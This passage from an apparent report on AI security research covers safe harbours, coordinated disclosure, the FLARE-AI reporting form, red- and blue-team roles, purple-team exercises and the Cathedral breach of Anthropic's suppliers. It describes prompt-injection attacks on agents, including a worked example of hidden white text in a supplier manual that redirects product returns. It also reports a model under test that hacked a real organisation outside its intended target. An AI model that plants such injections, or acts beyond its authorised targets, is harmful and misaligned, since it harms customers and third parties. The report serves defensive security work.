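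Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, reviewed ten measures on advanced AI from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), including four that are now law. The measures put duties on large developers and none on researchers, but none has a safe harbour for people who use advanced models in authorised security work. Disclose.io infers that a developer legally required to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a tester's request. Connecticut's law comes closest to protecting testers, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

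### Britain and the European Union

Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* notes. Parliament passed the Act without a specific defence for good-faith research, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one. A person commits the offence only if they know the access is unauthorised, so a company's written permission is especially valuable to a British researcher.

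EU law mostly puts duties on companies. Longpre and colleagues point out that the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for handling reported flaws, and that the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software makers. Article 73 of the AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But each country's criminal law still determines whether the person who found the flaw committed a crime. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who report flaws if they meet set conditions, but a Belgian hacker can't assume that a neighbouring country does the same.

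### What companies promise

A company can remove much of this risk itself by promising to treat a researcher's work as authorised. Hacking laws depend on authorisation, so the promise changes her legal position.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quoted Anthropic's terms in January 2026, before Anthropic moved its security reports to a paid bounty. IBM (2025) has its own policy. HackerOne offers two standard promises that any company on its platform can adopt.

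| Promise | Research it covers | Main conditions | Would it cover the certificate test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, January 2026 | Finding a reportable vulnerability | Do only what is needed to prove the flaw; agree on when to publish | Probably not |
| OpenAI's safe harbour, widened in 2024 | Security, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Unclear where the last two categories end | Possibly, for an academic |
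| IBM's policy, 2025 | Security flaws | Avoid harm to people and to IBM | No |
| HackerOne's Gold Standard, 2022 | Security flaws | On by default in new programmes | Probably not |
| HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor, 2026 | Unintended outputs, safety bypasses, unreliable behaviour | The company must opt in | Yes, at a company that has adopted it |

A company's promise to protect researchers is much weaker if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta both reserved the right to do in 2024. Under HackerOne's terms, the two sides should first try to agree and then look to common practice, and the company can't withdraw protection afterwards because it dislikes the finding.

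A company that adopts the AI version also agrees to waive some of its terms of service for the research and to support the researcher if someone else sues her, according to HackerOne (2026). The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the shop adopted it, the researcher could test the shop's agent, but a company that rents its model couldn't authorize her to attack the developer's service. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't identify which customers have adopted the AI version.

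### The 2024 proposal and what came of it

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised and waives any terms that forbid it. The protection would cover every kind of behaviour the usage policy bans, including the forged certificate. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid harming users, stop if they found private data and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

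The second, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend good-faith researchers, let them appeal and restore accounts it closed by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review, so that it couldn't turn down research just because the results might embarrass it.

One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a malicious user gains nothing. This is convincing for protection from lawsuits, since a criminal was never relying on the company's promise. It is weaker for protection from account closure. If someone is extracting instructions for making a pathogen, closing the account stops them that day, while a finding of bad faith would come after they have the instructions.

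For accounts, the paper proposes that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for misuse through them. Companies would also not have to vet everyone themselves, though the paper acknowledges that they might pick only a few convenient partners. A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal law. Some outputs, especially sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate or possess even for a test, and the paper recommends that governments deal with those cases.

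OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal. HackerOne's AI safe harbour adopts much of the proposal's legal half, and HackerOne lists *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a version for US policymakers, among the recommendations it follows. The technical half has made less progress. In its announcement, HackerOne does not commit to keeping researchers' accounts open. The laboratories' private programmes admit only people the company has chosen, as does OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. CyberScoop reports that some members of that network take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

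### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public later on an agreed schedule. Security researchers developed the practice for software over about three decades. For the flaw in the shop's letter page, it would go like this:

1. The researcher proves the flaw with two test accounts of her own and stops. If she sees a real customer's letter, she reports that immediately and deletes her copy.
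2. She sends the shop a private report with steps to reproduce the flaw, and they agree on a date for publication.
3. The shop reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. If it doesn't answer, or the same flaw affects several companies, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies and helps them agree on a timetable.
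4. The shop's engineers deploy a fix and retest it.
5. If other companies install the same software, an authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that security teams everywhere use.
6. The researcher and the shop publish. Anyone who runs the software can look up the number, see which versions have the flaw and update.

The deadline gives the company time to repair the flaw and a reason to do it. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders makes companies patch flaws much faster.

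### Where the process strains

The second step is hard for the researcher with the film-script story because she has six companies to tell. This situation is common. In the injection competition described earlier, one family of attacks worked on nine models. Suppose each of her six companies has an 80% chance of reducing the problem within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all six do so is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If she publishes after 90 days, at least one model will probably still be exposed, but waiting for the slowest company would leave users of the other five uninformed for longer.

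A researcher who reports a flaw to one company can't count on it to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects those competitors too.

The fourth step may never happen. Retraining might cut the story's success rate from 60% to 4%, but nobody has agreed on what rate counts as fixed. A developer that rents out its model can at least change it for everyone at once. If the weights can be downloaded, as with the model behind the shop's agent, the developer can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have. A 90-day deadline then gives those people time to prepare, for example by restricting tools, but it may not end with a complete repair.

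CVE numbers also suit AI models poorly, because a CVE record lists the versions to replace. Users of a rented model often can't see its version, and they may be unable to reproduce the flaw after the developer changes something. The shop retrained its downloaded model in February, so even a precise record for the original wouldn't establish whether the shop's version has the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms either include a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

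Longpre and colleagues count only two CVEs related to machine learning. That looks too low if it includes applications, since Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a prompt injection that could leak data from its Copilot assistant. CVE identifiers can work when the flaw is in a product with one owner who can repair it, but they work much less well for a weakness that many models share in how they respond to a story.

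New public systems for handling flaws also deal mostly with software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse that checks software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and passes them on through CERT's disclosure platform. The film-script story involves a flaw in AI itself, which doesn't fit that description.

### FLARE-AI

In June 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source form meant to let researchers report a flaw once, even when it affects many models. Its developers surveyed existing reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026 and found that they varied in what they accepted and how much information they required.

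| System | Accepts reports of | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | Yes |
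| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | All types, any system | 7 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an independent incident repository | All types, any system | 9 | No |
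| OECD framework, from the club of mostly rich countries | All types, any system | 7 | No |
| FLARE-AI | All types, any system | 6 | Yes |

A researcher who reported one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bounty, CERT and MITRE would have to fill in at least 45 required fields, many of them for the same facts in different formats.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. The other two are whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers determine which of four types the report is. The film-script story has harmed nobody yet but could help a forger, so it would be a vulnerability report.

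The form then asks only questions relevant to that type. The core of a report is the affected system, the class of flaw, a description and the likely impact. Reporters can add steps to reproduce the flaw, test statistics, evidence files, a session number so the developer can find its logs, and any plans to publish. They rate severity separately for one person and for society, because a slight bias in one answer can matter a great deal across millions of users. Contact details are optional.

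The paper includes a sample report about an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models through ordinary queries. The report lists high severity, uncommon prevalence and planned publication within 30 days. It also records that harm has already occurred, although the researcher found the flaw by testing. Ordinary reporters will probably also blur the distinction between actual harm and a flaw found in testing, and their answer affects where a report goes.

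At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the tagged models and the type of flaw, including developers, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can choose among dozens of them or download the file. FLARE-AI sends the report to the chosen recipients through direct software connections or official email addresses, and it can convert the report into the format CERT uses. For the film-script story, the researcher would tag six models and send one report to all six developers. The form doesn't replace a legally required report to a regulator.

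The form has had little testing so far. Between June and August 2025, the developers showed prototypes to the experts they consulted, who came mostly from North America and Europe. Security researchers in the group used the form to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model and a description box for each file. This shows that people can complete the form. The developers haven't yet measured whether it brings in more reports, speeds up triage or gets more flaws fixed, but they plan to study this in future work.

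### The case against telling everyone

Reporting an unfixed flaw to more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a working attack before the developers have dealt with it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and about 33% with 20. The danger is greater for AI because one attack can work on many models and may keep working for months after a partial fix. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers and that people could abuse the reporting system.

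FLARE-AI reduces the first risk by storing no reports centrally and letting the reporter choose who gets them. It also plans to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only public information. But every recipient keeps a copy, and a small developer without a security team may protect it badly.

Secrecy also has risks. If the researcher tells only one developer, the other five can't retrain their models, and criminals may find the same story on their own. The best compromise is probably to send the full text only to developers whose models she has tested, and to give databases and the public a general description with success rates. The shop doesn't need the exact wording to stop its agent from producing official-looking documents, and a forger who reads only the description still has to write the story.

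## Who does what when insiders and outsiders work on the same systems?

A researcher can report a flaw to the right company and still see nothing happen because nobody there knows whose job it is to confirm or repair it. At the online shop, the blue team could share that work with contracted testers, bounty hunters and an internal red team. The retail group that owns the shop could employ the red team to attack its systems all year.

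### Dividing the work

This is one sensible division for the shop.

| Task | Blue team | Internal red team | Contracted testers | Bounty hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Leads | Reports missing systems | Report missing systems | Report missing systems, usually by accident |
| Design review | Leads | Argues the attacker's side | Advise on the riskiest systems | No part |
| Continuous tests | Runs them after every change | Writes new attacks for them | No part | Supply attacks through their reports |
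| Monitoring | Leads | Checks that alarms go off | Check alarms in unannounced tests | No part |
| New attack discovery | Passes on clues from real incidents | Leads on systems closed to outsiders | Lead on the system in their contract | Lead on anything public |
| Validation | Leads | Settles disputes | Supply proof | Supply proof |
| Repair | Leads | Advises | Advise | Advise, if asked |
| Retest | Checks that the fix is live | Leads | Retest their own findings | Try again, for a further reward |
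| Disclosure | Agrees the date and tells customers | Reports flaws in suppliers' software | Publish only if the contract allows it | Publish on the agreed date |

The blue team leads on inventory, monitoring and repair because those jobs need access that few outsiders should have. Finding unrecorded AI systems requires searching sign-on records and card payments, and monitoring requires reading customers' conversations. Software now does much of the reading. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all security alerts before an analyst sees them, and the company is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). People still make the high-impact decisions. At the shop, software could disable the agent's email tool for one conversation, but a person should decide whether to switch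 the agent off during a sale.

Several groups lead attack discovery because each can reach different parts of the system. Only the internal red team can reasonably attack the process that retrains the agent on customers' conversations. Contracted testers can spend two weeks on the document store, and a bug hunter with a supplier's account will try things that neither the red team nor the testers considered.

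Incentives matter most in validation. A hunter earns more if the shop rates her finding as critical, while the head of customer service, who owns the agent, would prefer a minor rating that lets the shop keep a popular feature. An analyst whose pay doesn't depend on the rating should set the severity.

Fixes need independent retesting, because an engineer who has written a fix tends to test the attack she had in mind, while somebody who hasn't seen the fix will try others. An internal red team is only partly independent, since it answers to the same chief executive as the engineers and may not want to delay an important launch. Contracted testers are not fully independent either, because they want the next contract. Bounty hunters have neither worry, so it makes sense to invite back the one who found the original flaw and pay them again if they get through.

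CoSAI divides the work differently, into five groups of roles. Implementers and engineers build the systems and their protections. Operations and monitoring staff watch the systems and respond to incidents. Security validation and red teams attack the systems. These three groups correspond roughly to the first two columns of the table. The other two, strategic leadership and compliance, have no separate column. CoSAI does not list outsiders as a separate group.

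The shop needs both leadership and compliance staff. If the blue team wants to disconnect the supplier folder for a week and the head of customer service refuses, someone above both of them has to decide. CoSAI observes that many organisations struggle with the question "Who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision?" Compliance staff record which model version was running and what the team did about each report. CoSAI also wants them to monitor continuously.

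In a small company, one person may hold three of these roles. If the company can separate only two roles, they should be repair and retesting.

### One report, from arrival to regression test

After the June incident, the shop restricted the agent's email tool to the address of the customer in the conversation. Suppose that in September it opens a small bounty and gives approved hunters supplier accounts on a test copy with invented customers. One hunter uploads a lamp manual with a line of white text giving a new address for returns. When she asks the agent, as a customer, how to return the lamp, it tells her to use that address. A dishonest supplier could collect many lamps this way without leaking any letters.

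Her report includes the manual, the question she asked, the session numbers and her results, which show a false address in 14 of 20 conversations. OpenAI pays bonuses for this kind of detail because, according to Help Net Security, a reliable proof isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker can exploit it.

The analyst on duty in the blue team replies with a report number and checks for duplicates. She also has to decide where to send the report, because it doesn't describe a conventional software flaw. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both triage such reports and may pass them to each other depending on scope and ownership. The shop is small enough for the analyst to keep the report herself until it has an owner.

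Operations staff then search the live agent's logs for any answer that contains an address other than the shop's own. They do this before validation because a real supplier may already have tried the same thing. They find nothing, but the analyst still disconnects the supplier folder, so the agent stops answering questions about manuals for a few days.

In the afternoon, a second engineer runs the attack 20 times on a fresh test copy and gets 11 false addresses. The gap between 11 and 14 could easily be chance. She also finds that the attack would work in the live shop. Somebody has looked through new supplier files there since June, but a person reading the page can't see white text. The analyst rates the finding as high, and the shop pays the hunter then, so she doesn't have to wait for the repair.

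On Tuesday a web engineer, listed in the inventory as responsible for the agent's code, changes how the agent handles returns. Ordinary code now inserts the address from the shop's records and blocks any answer that contains a different address. He deploys the change and checks that all four servers are running it.

On Wednesday the internal red team gets round the code with a manual that tells customers to leave parcels at "the blue door opposite the station", which the code doesn't recognise as an address. The engineer stops trying to recognise bad answers and has the agent reply to every question about where to send a parcel with a link to the returns page. On Thursday the red team and the hunter both fail to get round the new version.

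The engineer then adds the original manual and the blue-door version to the permanent test suite. The agent passes only if its answer contains the link and no other directions. Code checks for the link, and a model checks for other directions. The red team keeps several other wordings private so that they can't be used in retraining. Meanwhile, operations staff search the inventory for other agents in the group that read suppliers' files.

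The compliance officer closes the record and agrees on a publication date with the hunter. The flaw doesn't need a CVE number because nobody else runs the shop's code. If it did, the shop could follow OpenAI, which shares a reserved CVE number with the reporter before the entry becomes public and credits her by name or alias if she asks.

### Purple-team exercises

The hunter and the shop exchanged a report, a payment and a few messages over four days. She worked without seeing the logs, and the analyst never saw her earlier attempts, some of which may have nearly succeeded.

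In a purple-team exercise, both sides see all of this while the attack runs. Suppose the red team spends an afternoon with the people who monitor the agent. An attacker saves the lamp manual, with its hidden line, in the supplier folder and tells the group. The analyst sees no alert and finds that the log recorded the hidden line, but the text detector checked only the customer's messages. An engineer sets the detector to check retrieved text too, and the attacker saves the file again. This time an alert goes out, but to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. They fix that and start on the next attack. The group could get through six rounds like this by the end of the day, which would take weeks through bounty reports.

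Because the defenders know that an attack is coming, the exercise can't show whether they would notice an unexpected one. CISA's team tested that in 2022, when it moved through a large organisation undetected. The exercise works best after an unannounced test has shown that the defenders missed something, or after a repair has added a new alarm. It also shows the attackers in detail what the defenders can't see. A company can reasonably share that with its own red team or with contracted testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, but hardly with everyone who registers for a bug bounty.

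*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an example that comes fairly close to this practice. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and they attacked the released version afterwards.

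The team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through text it read, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. A tester who knew only software might have filed the two flaws as harmless, and one who knew only models would probably not have found them.

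OpenAI says its work with the two governments' institutes involved rapid feedback to fix such problems. It doesn't describe defenders adjusting their alarms during an attack, so the work was closer to joint red teaming than to a full purple-team exercise. CAISI's staff also had an advantage over contracted testers because they don't depend on OpenAI for their next job.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

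A much less cooperative exchange became public in October 2026. Former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting department, had founded a company called Cathedral a few months earlier to sell AI security tools to government and business. Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty and got into some of them. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October, according to *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and had a statement from Anthropic.

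Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral told Anthropic in early October and also told the software makers, who have not been publicly named for security reasons.

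Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its code or its model weights. It closed the access paths, informed federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It has found no sign that anybody else used the flaws.

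The two companies disagree about less than the headlines suggest.

| Point | Cathedral | Anthropic | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | AI agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software | Not necessarily |
| Systems reached | Transcripts, pay, job offers, Slack messages about advanced models | A limited set of business systems; no code, weights or conversations with Claude | Mostly in emphasis |
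| Conduct | Kept access to data to the absolute minimum | Broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it did | Yes |
| Importance | A "wake-up call" for every company in America | Overstates the implications for national security | Yes |

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* presents the timing as a contest in which human researchers failed for days and AI agents then succeeded in hours. The longest retelling of the Post's article, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the claim about days of failure to Anthropic's spokesperson and reports that Cathedral first attacked Anthropic's own software, then moved to the suppliers' tools. If the target and the method changed at the same time, the case can't show how much faster the agents were than people. It's equally possible that the suppliers' software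 was easier to break into. The 12 hours are still worrying, because an attacker can change targets too.

Anthropic's list of what Cathedral didn't reach is reassuring, but the Slack messages could still be sensitive, because staff can discuss a research idea or an unreleased model's weaknesses without pasting in any code. Neither company has published the messages, understandably, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive they were.

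Anthropic also said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and that it shut off the access "the same day". That could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If Anthropic cut the access on the day of the alert, its blue team caught an intruder without help. If it waited for the report, the alert had little effect, as happened at Hugging Face in July. The monitoring may also have missed some of the activity, and the agents needed less than 12 hours to find the path, so they could have read a good deal before anyone acted.

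Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He called the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but said the whole industry struggles with outside applications connected to company systems. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point to TechRadar, saying the agents got in "the same way attackers get into everyone else, through the vendors".

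Both companies had reasons to shape the story. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral sells security services, three federal agencies had recently hired it, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that the report had circulated in government and suggested that Chinese hackers might not be far behind. Cathedral benefits from that fear, but the flaws are still real.

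### What the rules of engagement have to settle

Rules of engagement set out in writing what a tester may touch, when to stop and what to report. The argument between Cathedral and Anthropic is largely about these rules, and four of them would matter just as much in the shop's bug bounty.

**Supplier systems.** Anthropic's old unpaid programme excluded third parties' systems. Cathedral worked under the paid bounty, and the breach that Anthropic has publicly described is incomplete disclosure, not the choice of route. The shop's safe harbour could not authorise an attack on its email company's servers, even if the shop wanted hunters to test them.

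The shop has two workable options. It can ask the supplier for written permission, which a large email company may refuse. Or it can let hunters test only its own side of the connection, by giving them a working key to its email account and asking what they can reach with it. This test would reveal a key with too many permissions, but not a bug in the supplier's code. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's safety bounty requires hunters to follow third parties' terms of service when they test the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools.

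The rules should also tell hunters what to do if they come across a supplier's flaw anyway. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a useful model because it covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. A security engineer who did not make the discovery reviews each finding before it goes out. OpenAI then reports the flaw privately, normally through the supplier's own channel, and checks whether it uses the affected product itself. Cathedral's notice to the software makers follows the same principle.

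**When to stop.** Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum, but the agents reached transcripts, pay details and chat messages. Whether that was the minimum depends on what Cathedral was trying to prove. One salary record is enough to show that personnel data is exposed, but not that the same weakness leads to Slack, and a company that hears only about the salary record may underestimate the flaw.

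The shop could set a limit, such as one record from each system, and require testers to call before moving to another system. It then has to answer promptly, because testers left waiting for two days will either give up or carry on without permission.

Written rules aren't enough for AI agents. An agent that makes one request a second can open 3,600 letters in an hour, so a tester who checks on it hourly may not find out that it passed the limit until 59 minutes later. The software that runs the agent has to count the records it opens and stop it at the limit. It also has to enforce the list of targets. In the most serious of the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, the model was told to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website, and it hacked the organisation behind that website, SiliconANGLE reports. Blocking every network address that wasn't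 on a permitted list would have prevented this.

The simplest way to protect customers is to keep testers away from their accounts and data. OpenAI's safety bounty requires hunters to use test accounts and forbids them from putting real accounts at risk, ITPro reports. If testers do see real data, the rules should state where they may store it and when they must delete it.

If a hunter's agent runs on a rented model, the company that hosts the model receives every letter the agent opens and may keep a copy for weeks. The shop's rules should therefore list the models that a hunter may use on real data, or require one that runs on her own machine. They should also specify who may see drafts and other descriptions of a flaw before it is repaired. Cathedral's report circulated in government, and a newspaper reviewed a draft.

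Anthropic's complaint about disclosure matters because defenders need a complete account of a test to rule out other intruders. Suppose the shop's logs show 9,000 requests from a compromised account during a test, and the hunter's record accounts for 8,940 of them. The other 60 may be attempts she forgot to mention, or they may come from somebody else who found the same flaw. The blue team has to investigate them as a break-in until it knows. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of other intruders, but if Cathedral's report was as incomplete as Anthropic claims, reaching that conclusion took more work than it should have.

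A tester who uses agents has no good excuse for gaps in the record, since software can log every request automatically. The shop could ask for that record with each report, including failed attempts, and withhold part of the reward until it arrives. A shared record might also have settled the argument between Anthropic and Cathedral, because each company could have compared its logs with the other's.

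The company must also have a flaw retested after a supplier says it is fixed. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the attack paths are closed. The person who found the flaw can usually check this fastest, if they and the company are still willing to talk to each other.

### Cathedral alongside OpenAI's teams

On 2 November, a week after the Post's article, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would join its next internal security sprint, working alongside its staff and using its models. The earlier sprint took up a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*, so plenty of people who know the systems should be on hand.

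This arrangement makes most of the rules easier to follow. A researcher whose testing reaches a supplier's software can ask the person at the next desk whether to continue. OpenAI can record what the agents do in real time, and the data the agents read need not go to another company's model. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, also expects his researchers to test fixes, which bounty hunters do only when invited. On paper, the arrangement is much closer to a purple-team exercise than to the exchange with Anthropic.

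In return, OpenAI gets less independent testing. Cathedral decided on its own to attack Anthropic through Anthropic's suppliers, but it may do the same at OpenAI only if the sprint plan allows it. It is also harder for Cathedral to embarrass a paying customer than a company whose bounty anyone can enter. Researchers who use OpenAI's models may miss the same flaws as OpenAI's own agents, although Cathedral's people will bring different ideas about where to point the models.

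Cathedral also becomes a supplier, with accounts on OpenAI's systems and detailed knowledge of their weaknesses. In April, strangers were able to use Mythos through an outsider's environment, so it would be careless to leave Cathedral's accounts out of the inventory or keep them open after the sprint.

OpenAI could recover some of the lost independence by letting Cathedral choose some of its targets without telling the staff who monitor alerts. One senior person at OpenAI would know the plan and could stop the attack if it threatened customers. The monitoring staff would find out afterwards how much of the attack they had noticed.

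## How can an organisation tell whether its programme works?

Serious breaches are too rare for their absence to show much about whether a single company's security programme works. Suppose the retail group has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and a good programme would cut that to 5%. The group would have a 73% chance of getting through three years without a serious breach if it had no programme, and an 86% chance if it had one. Three years without a serious breach are therefore weak evidence that the programme made any difference.

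An organisation can learn more by measuring the steps of its security cycle, although there is no settled way to do so. Even for ordinary software, Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, noted that people had proposed few indicators of whether coordinated disclosure works well.

### Five measures and how they mislead

These five would cover most of the cycle. The figures are invented.

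| Measure | Formula | Retail group, this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | AI systems in the inventory ÷ estimated total | 153 ÷ 220 = 70% |
| Tested since last change | Systems whose latest test came after their latest change ÷ systems in the inventory | 92 ÷ 153 = 60% |
| Repair time | Time of the passed retest on the live system − time the report arrived | 4 days on average |
| Detection | Staged attacks that led to an alert somebody read ÷ all staged attacks | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
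| Outside discovery | Confirmed flaws that an outsider reported first ÷ all confirmed flaws | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

Inventory coverage can fall when an organisation finds more of its AI systems. After staff declared 15 tools that the searches had missed, the group's estimated total rose from 150 to about 220, so coverage fell from 92% to 70%. A manager whose bonus depended on coverage would have had an incentive not to ask staff. The group should therefore report the number of newly found systems alongside coverage.

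The share of systems tested since their last change depends heavily on the timetable. Suppose changes happen at random and a system has on average *c* of them between one scheduled test and the next. The system is up to date just after a test, and the chance that it still is falls as time passes. Averaged over the whole interval, the share of systems that are up to date is

(1 − e^(−*c*)) / *c*.

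With four changes a year and one annual test, *c* is 4 and the share is about 25%. With monthly tests, *c* is one third and the share is 85%. If the group instead tested each system two days after every change, the share would be about 98%.

But the formula counts only recorded changes. If the purchasing department connects a supplier folder to an agent in May without telling anyone, the agent still looks up to date because it passed its tests in April. The formula also gives a five-minute scan the same weight as a week of expert work. The group should set a minimum test for each kind of system and calculate the share separately for systems that can reach customers' data.

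Outsiders reported ten flaws, and the team repaired six of them in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days. The average repair time of four days looks good because it leaves out the other four flaws, which have been open for more than two months. If the team repairs those next quarter, after 100 days each, the average for all ten will rise to 42 days, and the team will look worst in the quarter when it cleared its backlog. A better figure is the share of reports with a verified fix within 30 days, which is 60% here and won't change when the old flaws are repaired. For flaws in a model's behaviour, the team also has to decide in advance what success rate counts as fixed, or it can declare a flaw fixed whenever it likes.

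If defenders detect nine out of ten attacks, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 55% because the sample is small. The red team can also unintentionally raise the figure by reusing last quarter's attacks, for which the defenders have already built alarms. An alarm that went off at every prompt would score 100%, so the group needs to report the share of alerts that are real alongside the detection rate.

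Outside discovery is the hardest of the five to interpret. If outsiders report the same ten flaws next year but a new scanner adds 60 trivial ones, the outsiders' share of all flaws found drops from 25% to 10%, although the hard flaws have not changed. Counting only severe flaws avoids this problem. A fall in outside reports can also mean that fewer people are looking.

The number of flaws reported to a bug bounty can depend strongly on how much it pays. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, tripling the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the reports from before and after the change. Confirmed flaws rose by about 37%, from roughly 35 a month to 48, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.67. Google's software is very unlikely to have become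 that much worse in the same month. A company that cut its rewards could receive fewer reports and mistake that for progress.

The retail group should therefore record its rewards and the number of active hunters along with the reports. It can also check how many valid outside reports described flaws it already knew about. If outsiders sent 16 valid reports and six described flaws already in the group's tracker, the group had already found 38% of the flaws reported. This figure depends much less on how many people were looking than the number of reports does. However, a high figure can also mean that the group is leaving known flaws unrepaired, so outsiders keep finding them.

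### Stages of maturity

Most companies start with an address for reports and repair what arrives, so repair time is the only one of the five measures they can calculate. A company that adds periodic tests needs at least a rough inventory to choose what to test, and it learns about its weaknesses once or twice a year.

With continuous testing, a change to a prompt or a tool starts a new round of attacks, and staged attacks check whether the alarms work. These tests can still miss problems that their designers overlooked. The most mature programmes therefore also bring in outsiders, through methods such as a bug bounty and unannounced contracted tests, and turn what they find into permanent tests.

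A company can be at different stages for different systems. The shop's agent might have continuous tests while a warehouse tool in the same group has never been tested. Opening an unpaid reporting address at the start is sensible, but a paid bounty should wait until the company can handle the reports. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness* (Walshe and Simpson, 2022), one programme operator says that a company without the expertise to evaluate submissions is "going to have a bad time".

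The best-known published model for ordinary software is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which is based on records of the security activities companies carry out. According to Walshe and Simpson, it grew from nine organisations in 2009 to 128 in the twelfth edition, which lists 122 activities. The share of those organisations with a bug bounty rose from 4% in the sixth edition to 15.6% in the twelfth. Few used feedback from operations teams to improve how they developed software, which is the learning step of the cycle.

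OWASP has published an AI Maturity Assessment, which adapts its older model for ordinary software. The assessment covers governance and responsible use as well as security. Both models score what a company does, so a high score shows that it has adopted many recommended practices. Nobody appears to have checked whether companies with higher scores on either model suffer fewer successful attacks.

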